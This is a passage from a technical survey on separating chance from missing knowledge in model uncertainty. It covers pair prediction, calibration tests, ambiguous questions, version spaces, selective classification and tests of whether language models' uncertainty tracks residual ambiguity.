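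Learning a second-order distribution directly from data would require a sample of true probabilities, but each input has only one true probability, and nobody observes it. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior. Müller and colleagues trained their networks with a known prior, but the posterior predictive those networks learned doesn't by itself separate chance from missing knowledge.

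### Two outcomes at the same input

Seeing two outcomes at the same input can help us tell chance from missing knowledge, which a single outcome can't do. If we toss a fair coin twice, all four pairs of results are equally likely. If we measure a noiseless function twice at the same input, the answers always match, even when we don't know which of two functions is the true one.

| Pair of outcomes | Fair coin | Coin with unknown 80% bias | Two noiseless functions |
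|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 25% | 34% | 50% |
| yes, no | 25% | 16% | 0% |
| no, yes | 25% | 16% | 0% |
| no, no | 25% | 34% | 50% |

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train models to predict such pairs. The epistemic variance then follows from the forecast:

epistemic variance = p(yes, yes) − p(yes)².

This gives 0 for the fair coin, 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for the biased coin, and 0.25 for the two functions, as in the variance split above. The title refers to a student who copies from a neighbour. Seeing the first outcome helps to predict the second only if the model didn't already have the correct probabilities. For the fair coin, the forecast stays at 50% after a first "yes", but for the two functions it rises to 100%.

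The two outcomes have to come from the real process. Two independent samples of a language model's answer to the same prompt would not work, because the first has no influence on the second. A model can learn to predict pairs through training with an ordinary log score, since a pair is an outcome with more possible values.

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, for each group of inputs it treats alike, its forecast matches the average of their true probabilities and its reported variance matches how much those probabilities vary. They proved that a model has this property exactly when its forecasts of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense.

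For such a model, the average squared gap between forecast and true probability equals the reported variance. The variance therefore measures the grouping loss, for which Perez-Lebel and colleagues could estimate only a lower bound from single outcomes. The calibrated model from the earlier example reports 75% on every question, although its answers are certain to be right on half of the questions and have an even chance on the rest. If that even chance is real randomness, two independent trials of the same question both come out right in 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 62.5% of cases. Subtracting 0.75² leaves 0.0625, the grouping loss calculated earlier.

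The reported variance V also limits how often large gaps can occur. For any chosen share β,

the gap is at least √(V ÷ β) for at most a share β of the inputs.

If a model forecasts 50% with a variance of 0.002, the true probability lies within 20 percentage points of 50% for at least 95% of such inputs. This guarantee applies across many inputs, not to any particular one. It also requires the model's forecasts of pairs to be calibrated. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, Johnson and colleagues show how to use a separate set of pairs to correct a miscalibrated model's intervals.

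The researchers tested the method on images that had each been labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who would choose each label, so disagreement among them counted as chance. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's reported variance with the actual squared gap.

| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
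|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty by how much its members disagree. Its actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but the disagreement did not change. Evidential deep learning uses one of the penalised losses that Bengs and colleagues criticise. Pair prediction was accurate on both versions, and its best variant classified the standard images as accurately as the ensemble.

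A second experiment used a small language model trained from scratch to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "that's an even number". Many statements are true of the same digit, so a true statement can have a low probability. Johnson and colleagues therefore divided the probability of a statement by its probability after the model had seen the same statement as a first answer. For a calibrated model, the chance that the statement is false is at most 1 minus this ratio.

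The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. It gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%, which rose to 3.2% after it had seen the statement once. The ratio of the first probability to the second was 0.25, which limited the chance of a false statement to 75%. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases reached about 10,000, mostly when the first answer was malformed. Even so, filtering by how far the ratio was from 1 let through more answers, with fewer false ones, than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. These were simple statements, and predicting pairs of long texts accurately is hard.

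### Testing a set of forecasts

Most datasets contain one outcome per input, so researchers have looked for tests that don't need pairs of outcomes. One approach is to test whether the true probability for each input lies within the range spanned by an ensemble's forecasts. In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) look for a calibrated weighted average of the forecasts, using a small network to learn weights that can vary by input. They then simulate outcomes from the resulting forecasts and check whether the calibration error on the real outcomes is larger than chance would explain.

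If no weighted average is calibrated, the set must exclude the true probability for at least some inputs, because the true probabilities are always calibrated. Passing the test doesn't prove that the set includes them. Suppose half of the coins in a collection land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%, and an ensemble forecasts both 40% and 60% for every coin. The average of 50% is calibrated over the whole collection, so the ensemble passes, although no coin's true probability is between 40% and 60%. An ensemble that forecasts both 0% and 100% for every coin also passes, because that range includes every probability.

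In simulations, the test wrongly rejected valid sets about as often as intended, while an earlier version with fixed weights usually accepted sets too readily. On two standard image datasets, the test's result depended considerably on which measure of calibration error Jürgens and colleagues used.

Hoarau proposes a criterion that also works with single outcomes. Among all inputs with the same reported second-order distribution, the frequency of "yes" should match the average of that distribution. This can expose a model that is overconfident only where its reported spread is large. It cannot verify the spread, because a model that says every fair coin is equally likely to be certain heads or certain tails has the right average and passes.

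### Questions with several valid answers

For language models, aleatoric uncertainty often comes from questions with more than one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2026) tests whether common uncertainty measures still work on such questions. The test requires knowing how likely each answer should be, so the paper adds probabilities based on text frequency to two existing question sets, producing MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553 questions).

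For each question, they searched the English Wikipedia for passages that contain both the question's keywords and a candidate answer, then had a language model check whether each passage stated the fact. For a question that asks for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. Counts from another large collection of web text produced similar distributions.

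They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's answer distribution to this reference distribution. It therefore measures how wrong the model is, whereas mutual information depends only on how much the candidate functions disagree.

Tomov and colleagues tested three families of measures on six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Consistency measures, such as semantic entropy, use the model's answers and their probabilities. Probes use its internal activations. The ensemble measure is the mutual information among three different language models. Each score below is the probability that a measure correctly ranks two questions by the model's actual epistemic uncertainty, so random guessing would score 0.5. TriviaQA, which has one accepted answer per question, is the comparison.

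| Family | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69–0.91 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Probes | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble was among the best measures on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA\*. Scores fell further as the reference distribution became more spread out, and on the most ambiguous questions many measures ranked the models' errors in the wrong order.

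The drop has a mathematical explanation. If only one answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. A model whose most likely answer has a probability of 40% can't have given the right answer a higher probability, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least about 0.92. When several answers are valid, a spread-out forecast may match the reference distribution perfectly. Tomov and colleagues proved that for any forecast over K answers, the epistemic uncertainty is zero under one possible reference distribution and at least ln K under another, so no calculation from the forecast alone can distinguish the two cases.

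The scores in the table, unlike the proof, depend on text frequencies, so how bad the measured failure is depends on whether those frequencies are the right standard. A model that always answers "Elsa" gives a valid answer every time, but has high epistemic uncertainty by this definition because it never says "Anna". Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

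Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, had the more practical goal of predicting whether an answer is wrong when any valid answer counts as right. They trained a classifier to estimate whether a question is ambiguous. One of their methods uses this estimate to blend two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones.

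They measured how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as the model withholds the most doubtful ones, with 0 for random and 1 for ideal. For Qwen3-14B, blending raised the score of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. When the baseline already combined six uncertainty measures, the gains were only 0.016 and 0.008. Part of the larger gains over semantic entropy alone probably comes from other features the classifier uses. Some combinations of method and measure got worse. For these two datasets, the researchers also tuned their predictors on the same data they reported, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

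The finding is compatible with the proof by Tomov and colleagues because the classifier learned from questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, and those labels add information that a single forecast lacks. The classifier's signal helped even though it was weak, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.73 across five models and three datasets.

### Whether the split is well defined

Critics object that the distinction depends on the model and on the question. Bengs and colleagues argue that there is no true amount of epistemic uncertainty to discover, because it isn't a property of the data. Epistemic uncertainty increases when a learner considers a larger set of functions, and it can also increase when the prior is less informative. If we allow only straight lines plus noise, points scattered around a line are evidence of chance. If we also allow very irregular functions, the same scatter may be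 part of a pattern we haven't worked out yet.

The wording of a question matters in the same way. "Tell me about digit 2,506 of π" has many true answers, but asking "What is digit 2,506 of π?" leaves only one. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of asking how many levels Pac-Man has. Both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty levels off) are valid answers. They treat this uncertainty as aleatoric because it comes from the question. But the asker presumably had one meaning in mind, and a follow-up question would reveal it. Tomov and colleagues therefore distinguish questions that a clarification can resolve from questions that have several valid answers no matter how precisely they are worded.

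Yang and colleagues respond to the dispute by avoiding the two terms. They use "first-order" for uncertainty that comes from the question itself and "second-order" for everything else. This makes the assumption explicit, but someone must still decide which answers count as valid.

Another response is to state the family, the prior and the question before calculating anything. Both decompositions then have definite values, and people who disagree about them can trace the disagreement to a particular assumption. But the values can still be misleading if the family is wrong. Hoarau discusses the related criticism that the spread of predictions leaves out bias, the distance between their average and the truth. The members of the image ensemble, for example, continued to agree while their errors grew.

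Pair prediction doesn't need a family, because it compares forecasts with repeated outcomes, but someone still has to decide what stays the same between repetitions. In another experiment by Johnson and colleagues, a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who could see where the ice was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. Both demonstrations in each pair had the patch in the same place, so when it was hidden, the first route helped predict the second. The model's uncertainty about the route therefore counted as missing knowledge, and the decoding method rejected routes across the lake. If the researchers had moved the patch between the two demonstrations, its position would have looked like chance.

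## Working out which functions still fit the data

Repeated measurements can separate chance from missing knowledge, but they don't show which functions still fit the data. To find out how much the possible answers at a new input differ, an evaluator has to work with the candidate functions themselves.

Write F for the reference family and D for the observations (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. The consistent set is

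H(D) = all functions f in F with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every observation i.

Machine learning researchers usually call this set the version space. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented a method that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, then eliminates any rule that conflicts with a new example. The program Meta-DENDRAL used the method to learn rules about chemical spectroscopy.

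### Building the set

If the family is finite, a program can check every function against every observation. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, give the example of a bar with n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever another, the peacemaker, is absent. The owner doesn't know which two customers these are, so there are n · (n − 1) possible rules. With ten customers, the program has to check only 90 rules, although 1,024 groups could turn up.

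Nobody can list every function in an infinite family, but the family's structure may show where they agree. Li and colleagues also describe roads whose cost is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. Suppose a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Infinitely many sets of weights fit, but all of them give a road with features (0, 1, 1) a cost of 3 − 1 = 2, because its features are the first road's minus the second's. A road with features (0, 0, 1) could have any cost.

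Another family is the Lipschitz functions, which change by at most L per unit of x. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) builds version spaces from these functions. Each observation (xᵢ, yᵢ) limits the value at a new input x to the range from yᵢ − L · |x − xᵢ| to yᵢ + L · |x − xᵢ|, and the possible values are those that fall within every range. If f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and L = 2, then f(2) can be any value from −1 to 3.

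Lei and Cooper build their set of functions by random sampling. They describe each function by a few parameters, such as the height, centre and width of a bell-shaped curve. They draw many parameter values from a broad distribution and keep those whose functions come within a small tolerance of every observation. The variance of the retained functions' values at each input measures the remaining ambiguity there. Retained bell-shaped curves usually disagree most around the uncertain peak, while S-shaped logistic curves disagree most where they rise or fall.

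The tolerance is necessary because a random draw almost never fits the data exactly, but it also adds ambiguity that isn't in the data. For example, suppose the functions are straight lines a + b · x, with a and b each drawn uniformly from −5 to 5. Only one line passes through both f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. With a tolerance of 0.1 at each point, about 1 draw in 2,500 fits, and the lines that fit differ by up to 0.6 at x = 2 and 3.8 at x = 10. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 makes these differences ten times smaller, but then only 1 draw in 250,000 fits.

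A Gaussian process, the probability distribution over functions that Akata and colleagues used to generate curves, doesn't need sampling. Its covariance function k states how strongly the values at two inputs go together before any data arrive. Write K for the table of covariances between the observed inputs, k(x) for the list of covariances between x and those inputs, and y for the list of observed values. If the prior mean is zero and the data have no noise, the posterior at x is a bell curve with

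mean = k(x)ᵀ · K⁻¹ · y,

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ · K⁻¹ · k(x).

A common choice of covariance is exp(−(x − x′)² ÷ 2), which gives every value a prior standard deviation of 1. Given f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, the forecast at x = 2 is 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.74. At x = 3, it is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the data have almost no influence there. The rule x³ fits both observations and gives 27 at x = 3, but this prior makes that value practically impossible.

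### Largest disagreement and variance

The width at an input is the largest disagreement between any two members of the consistent set:

W(x) = the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all f and g in H(D).

Variance also depends on each member's weight. The table gives both for the four rules from the first section, weighted equally.

| Input | x | x² | x³ | x mod 2 | Width | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
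| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 1 | 26 | 105 |

The variance is at most W² ÷ 4, which it reaches when half the weight is at each extreme. If the width W is zero, the variance is therefore also zero.

Width doesn't require choosing weights, but a single far-fetched function can determine it. Suppose that at one input, functions with 99% of the weight predict 0 and the rest predict 10. The width is 10 and the variance is 0.99. At another input, half the weight is on 0 and half on 4, so the width and variance are both 4. The first input is therefore more ambiguous by width but less ambiguous by variance.

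Lei and Cooper use variance because it changes smoothly from one input to the next. They say its exact scale matters little because their test compares only the ranking of the inputs. But as the example shows, choosing variance over width can change that ranking. Variance is also easier than width to estimate from samples. If a function with 1% of the weight determines the width, 100 random draws will miss it 37% of the time.

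With an unbounded distribution such as a Gaussian process, the width is infinite wherever the data leave any uncertainty, so only variance is useful.

### Why more data can increase the variance

Adding noise-free observations can't increase the width. Suppose D′ contains all the observations in D and some new ones. A function that fits everything in D′ also fits everything in D, so H(D′) is a subset of H(D). The width is the largest disagreement between any two functions in the set, so a subset can't have a greater width. Lei and Cooper call this contraction. The argument also works with a tolerance, as long as the tolerance stays the same.

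The variance has no such guarantee, because ruling out functions also changes the relative weight of the remaining predictions. The four rules show this. At x = −1, the rules x and x³ give −1, while x² and x mod 2 give 1 (taking remainders as positive), so a measurement there rules out two of the four rules.

| Observations | Rules left | Width at 2 | Variance at 2 | Width at 3 | Variance at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
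| f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 | all four | 8 | 8.75 | 26 | 105 |
| the same, and f(−1) = −1 | x, x³ | 6 | 9 | 24 | 144 |
| the same, and f(−1) = 1 | x², x mod 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

If the result is −1, the width falls at both inputs but the variance rises, because the measurement rules out two predictions in the middle or near one end and leaves two that are far apart.

The increase can be much larger when the weights are unequal. Suppose three functions predict 0, 1 and −1, with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The variance is

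0.9 · 0² + 0.05 · 1² + 0.05 · (−1)² = 0.1.

If an observation rules out the first function, the other two have a weight of one half each, and the variance is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1. The width stays at 2. An ideal reasoner can therefore become less sure after learning something, because the new fact rules out what had seemed the best explanation.

Such increases have to be balanced by decreases in other cases. By the law of total variance,

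variance now = expected variance after the observation + variance of the possible new means.

The last term can't be negative, so a reasoner never expects a measurement to raise the variance. Before the measurement at x = −1, the two results are equally likely, so the expected variance at x = 3 is (144 + 16) ÷ 2 = 80, down from 105. The difference of 25 is the variance of the two possible new means, 15 and 5.

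This limits what Lei and Cooper can conclude from contraction. They argue that because the consistent set can't expand, any temporary rise in a model's uncertainty as evidence accumulates must come from a change in the model's beliefs. That is correct, but an ideal reasoner's beliefs can change in the same way, so a rise is a sign of a mistake only if the reference variance did not also rise at that step.

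Comparing the model with a Gaussian process doesn't settle the question. If the process has a fixed covariance function, its variance depends only on where the measurements were made, not on their results. The variance after a measurement is therefore the same whatever the result, and since it can't rise on average, it can't rise at all. Lei and Cooper's comparison process had fixed settings, so it could never have become less certain, even where a reasoner with a different family of functions should.

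### Answering only when every member agrees

If the true function is in the family and the data contain no noise, it is also in the consistent set, so any answer that all members of the set agree on must be right. When their numerical predictions differ slightly, the midpoint between the highest and lowest is off by at most half the difference between them.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied a yes-or-no classifier that answers when all the functions that still fit the data agree and otherwise declines. They proved that no other method can answer more often and still guarantee that it is never wrong. Wherever two of these functions disagree, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) therefore gives the largest share of inputs that can be answered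 with this guarantee as 1 minus the probability that the functions disagree about a new input.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also derived a guarantee for finite families. Write |F| for the number of functions and m for the number of random examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

share of inputs answered ≥ 1 − (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ m.

The proof starts with any group of functions that all agree on less than a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs. The whole group can fit m random examples only if every example falls where its members agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. A family of |F| functions contains 2^|F| groups, so the probability that at least one such group fits all the examples is at most 2^|F| · (1 − ε)^m. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee.

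With 100 functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the classifier answers at least 92.8% of inputs with 95% probability. By the standard bound for finite families, any function that fits those examples is wrong on at most 0.8% of inputs, with the same probability. Avoiding every error can therefore mean withholding many more answers than would have been wrong. The guarantee can't be much better in general, because if each function outputs "yes" for one input and "no" for the rest, each "no" example rules out at most one function.

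The problem can be far worse with infinite families of functions. El-Yaniv and Wiener placed points on two arcs that curve towards each other, with a straight line between them as the true boundary. Between any two neighbouring known points on an arc, another line could cut off the part that bulges outwards and still fit the data. The lines that fit the data therefore disagree about practically every new point, and the classifier never answers, however many examples it has. The same method has a useful guarantee when the points come from a mixture of bell-curve distributions.

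Whether any guarantee holds for all distributions depends on the family's star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some function in the family has, for each input, another function in the family that differs from it at that input but at no other input in the set. For rules that output "yes" above a threshold, the star number is 2. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), if the star number is s, the best method makes at most s · log T refusals over T random examples. If the star number is infinite, no such limit exists.

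Li and colleagues require a learner's predictions to be right even if an opponent chooses the questions. When the learner can't guarantee this, it must say "I don't know", and it is then told the true value. If the family F is finite and there is no noise, each value learned this way rules out at least one remaining function. The learner can therefore say "I don't know" at most |F| − 1 times, or 89 times for the bar with ten customers.

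The learner can often answer without identifying the function. In another of the paper's examples, the unknown function is the distance to a hidden point on a map. Two measured distances usually leave two possible points, but any place on the line through the two measuring sites is equally far from both points, so the learner can give the right distance anywhere on that line.

Never being wrong can also require an enormous number of examples. Suppose a lock opens for exactly one setting of 20 switches. A learner that must never be wrong may have to see all but one of the 1,048,576 settings before it is sure, while a learner that always guesses "closed" until it sees the lock open makes only one mistake. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for absolute certainty "excessively strong" for this reason. A user who can tolerate a few errors will usually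 prefer a forecast that weights the functions that still fit the data.

### How much depends on the chosen family

Agreement among the functions that fit the data protects against error only if the family includes the true function. Suppose a sensor gives the readings f(0) = 0, f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(1) = 1. Of the four rules, only x and x mod 2 fit these readings, and both predict 1.5 at x = 1.5. If the sensor can't give readings above 1, the true reading is 1 and both predictions are wrong.

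Later observations sometimes expose this kind of mistake. If the sensor reports 1 at x = 1.5, no rule in the family fits and the version space is empty, so either the family is wrong or the data contain noise. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* warns that version spaces easily become empty. But the evaluator gets no warning until the measurements rule out every member of the family.

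Other researchers have weakened the assumption that the learner can represent the truth exactly. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, extended the method of Li and colleagues to learners that can't. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, showed that under certain conditions a classifier that may decline to answer can match the best function in its family on the inputs it answers, while declining a smaller share of inputs as data grows. That best function may itself be wrong, so matching it doesn't guarantee correct answers, and the exact method is too hard to compute.

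A more basic objection is that the evaluator could have chosen another family, and the data don't determine which choice is right. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with an invented word. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if no one examines it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

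The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that if every possible function has equal weight, data about some inputs provide no information about the others, and no method of predicting the others is better than chance on average. For example, suppose a function gives "yes" or "no" for each of four inputs, so there are 16 possible functions. Once the outputs for two inputs are known, four functions still fit. At each remaining input, two of these give "yes" and two give "no", whatever the known outputs were.

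One reply is to give simpler functions more weight. Anyone who expects past data to help with new cases has already rejected equal weights for all possible functions, and a preference for simplicity is a natural alternative. Suppose each function gets a weight of one half to the power of its description length in bits, and that x takes one bit to describe, x² takes two, and x³ and x mod 2 take three each. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Compared with equal weights on these four functions, the variance falls from 8.75 to 5 at x = 2, and from 105 to 63 at x = 3.

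But description length depends on the language. Goodman noted that for someone who grows up with "grue" as a basic word, "green" needs a definition with a date. Similarly, if x mod 2 takes one bit and x takes three, the variances become 7.4 and 71. The difference is limited for general programming languages. If a c-bit program can translate one language into the other, the shortest descriptions differ by at most c bits, so the weights differ by a factor of at most 2^c. Even a ten-bit translator allows a factor of 1,024. Plenty of data can make up for this by ruling out wrong functions, but two noise-free observations don't change the relative weights of the functions that fit both.

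Changing the weights may have less effect on how inputs rank by ambiguity. With all three sets of weights, x = 3 is more ambiguous than x = 2, so a test that compares only ranks would treat the three sets alike. Changing the family of functions has a more serious effect. Far from the data, bell-shaped curves all approach zero, leaving almost no ambiguity, whereas polynomials that fit the same observations can differ without limit. A model that is very sure of its prediction at x = 100 would therefore be well aligned with the bell-shaped curves and badly aligned with the polynomials.

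The textbook chapter distinguishes between restricting the family of functions and preferring some functions within it. The distinction matters when the evaluator is wrong, because a function with a low weight can still become the leading candidate once the data rule out the alternatives, but a function outside the family never can. A broad family with unequal weights is therefore safer than a narrow one, though harder to compute with.

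The objection is weaker in controlled experiments because the experimenter generates the functions and can name the family in the prompt. Lei and Cooper named the family in their comparisons of uncertainty, so the model did not have to infer it. The model was not given their distribution over the parameters, however, and they describe the resulting variance as a reference signal, not a universally correct target. Outside such experiments, a model that is more confident than the reference may be overconfident, or it may have relevant information that the evaluator left out.

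Evaluators can also use several families of functions and report where they disagree. Li and colleagues give an example with the observations f(2) = 2 and f(8) = 4. One family contains the distances from an unknown point, |x − c|, and the other contains all straight lines. The only function that fits is |x − 4| in the first family and (x + 4) ÷ 3 in the second, so an evaluator who used just one family would find no ambiguity. But at x = 1, the distance function gives 3 and the line gives 5/3, so their combined learner answers "I don't know". Combining k families adds at most k − 1 refusals to the total that the separate learners need.

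McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues for a similar standard in science. A question is settled only if every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. For example, bad air and germs could both explain the symptoms, smells and death rates recorded during nineteenth-century epidemics. More records of the same kind might not have settled the matter, because both explanations predicted them. McCormick warns that language models tend to reduce such explanations to one fluent story. Researchers who claim to have found a mechanism should therefore state their assumptions, run tests that distinguish the candidates, or report which alternatives remain.

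None of these replies makes the choice of family unnecessary, so a claim that a model is overconfident still depends on it.

### Honesty as averaging over hypotheses

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that answer questions about the world. It proposes training a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, averaged over all possible explanations of a fixed dataset. It calls this honest because the answers depend only on the prior, the explanations considered and the data. The predictor gets no reward for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to say what people want to hear.

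Most written text records what someone claimed, not what is true. The proposal therefore stores "this author wrote X" as an observation and treats X as an unknown whose probability the predictor has to estimate. A widely repeated claim can still get a low probability if other evidence contradicts it.

Bengio and colleagues also define a form of overconfidence that ordinary calibration can miss. For a small number ρ, the predictor fails on a question if its probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior probability is more than ρ away from that same value. With ρ = 0.1, it fails if it gives more than 95% to a statement whose posterior probability is below 90%. In the four-rule problem with equal weights, a predictor that gives 99% to f(2) = 2 fails this test, even if that answer is right.

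Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, but they assume that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on almost all questions. That assumption is most of what they need to prove the result, because an answer within ρ ÷ 2 of the posterior can't be a failure by this definition. Whether real training converges in this way is an open engineering question, and they have not yet specified a complete method for preparing the data. Even with convergence, the predictor could be overconfident on rare questions.

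The wider argument for accuracy also assumes that the prior is broad, for example one that favours explanations with short descriptions, that at least one explanation under consideration is correct, and that the data become informative enough to identify the true causes as far as observations can. The family includes any explanation that someone could write as a computer program, so it is much more likely to contain the truth than a family of four rules. But some members of such a large family will disagree about almost any new case, so a predictor that answered only when they all agreed would hardly ever answer. Averaging their predictions always gives an answer, but that answer depends on the weight given to each explanation.

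More computation can bring the predictor closer to the posterior, but it can't correct a misleading posterior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may be wrong if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient.

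## Testing whether a model's uncertainty follows the ambiguity

The functions that fit a set of observations disagree more at some inputs than at others, and a good forecaster should be less certain where they disagree more. Lei and Cooper test whether language models do this by measuring uncertainty alignment, the rank correlation across inputs between a model's uncertainty and the residual ambiguity.

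### How the alignment score works

The model receives a few observations of a function and predicts its value at 41 inputs between −5 and 5. For each input, Lei and Cooper calculate the reference variance, the variance among sampled functions that fit the observations. They measure the model's uncertainty in one of two ways. The token measure is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the predicted number. The sampling measure is the variance of repeated answers to the same prompt. The comparisons of query methods use 50 answers per condition.

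The score is the Spearman correlation between reference variance and model uncertainty. To calculate it, we rank the inputs by each quantity and compare the ranks. Write n for the number of inputs and d for the difference between an input's two ranks. If there are no ties,

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 · (the sum of d² over all inputs) ÷ (n · (n² − 1)).

The score is 1 when both quantities rank the inputs in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The table applies this score to the four rules from the first section, with invented uncertainties for the model.

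| Input | Reference variance | Rank | Model's variance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 2 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 2 | 8.75 | 3 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 3 | 105 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 4 | 651 | 5 | 0.04 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the score is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. The score is high even though the model's variance at x = 4 is about 16,000 times too small. Because only ranks matter, high alignment shows that a model's uncertainty is larger where the ambiguity is larger, but a model whose uncertainty is a thousand times too small everywhere can still get a perfect score.

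The token measure also ignores the place value of each digit. Suppose each digit is one token, and the model is certain of every digit in a number except the last, for which all ten digits are equally likely. The number's total negative log-probability is then 2.3. The total would be the same if the first digit were the uncertain one instead, but for a number such as 1.23 the possible values would be spread a hundred times more widely. Even an ideal forecaster's token uncertainty may therefore rank inputs differently from the variance. Sampling avoids this problem, but 50 answers at each of 41 inputs require 2,050 prompts for a single set of observations.

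The 41 inputs are not 41 independent tests, because uncertainty usually changes gradually from one input to the next. Two unrelated curves can therefore have a high correlation by chance, so a reliable result needs many different functions.

Most of Lei and Cooper's tasks contain no noise. With noisy data, the variance of a good forecast reflects both the noise and uncertainty about the function, while the reference variance reflects only uncertainty about the function. If the noise is the same at every input, it adds a constant to the forecast variance and leaves the ranking unchanged. If some inputs are noisier than others, even an ideal forecaster could score well below 1.

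### Separate and joint queries

Lei and Cooper compared two ways of asking for the 41 predictions. In separate querying, which they call pointwise, each prompt contains the observations and a single new input. In joint querying, one prompt lists all the new inputs and the model returns the values in order, so each value can depend on the earlier ones.

Lei and Cooper measured alignment on bell-shaped (Gaussian) and S-shaped (logistic) curves. With a neutral prompt, alignment was weak or negative, so the models were sometimes more confident where the functions disagreed more. They then added a warning that the description was underdetermined and that many functions of the stated family could still fit. The warning improved alignment under separate querying but helped much less under joint querying.

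A model that became less confident by the same amount on every input would keep the same score, so the improvement means the warning changed which inputs the model was less sure about.

Lei and Cooper also tried an unrelated warning, that color, texture and smell can matter when discussing food, to check whether any warning would widen the spread of answers. They attribute the wider spread to warnings that concern the task. Another useful control would be to give the underdetermination warning when only one function fits the data, since a good forecaster should then disregard it.

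A wider spread is useful only if the answers still fit the data. Lei and Cooper checked whether each prediction could lie on some curve of the stated family that also passes through two observed points. For example, a bell curve with f(0) = 1 and f(2) = 1 must peak between these inputs, so it can't equal 0.8 at x = 1. Under separate querying, the share of predictions that passed this check stayed fairly high with every kind of prompt. The warning also made it harder to fit one curve to the repeated answers. The model therefore seems to have varied its answers among functions that fit the data, rather than adding arbitrary errors.

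Joint querying produced more impossible predictions, but its low alignment is harder to interpret because an ideal reasoner could also score badly on the token measure. Suppose the reasoner considers the four rules equally likely and gives the values at x = 2 and x = 3 in one list. It is unsure of the first value, but once it has written 4, the rule must be x² and the second value must be 9. The token uncertainty at x = 3 is then zero, although the reference variance is 105. The sampling measure is fairer for joint queries because the second value would still vary correctly among 1, 3, 9 and 27 across many lists.

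A coherent forecaster would give each value the same probability under both methods, averaged over many lists. Language models are often incoherent across separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for sets of bets that would guarantee a loss. For example, if a model gives an event 60% and its opposite 50%, a bettor using those probabilities would be willing to pay 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1.

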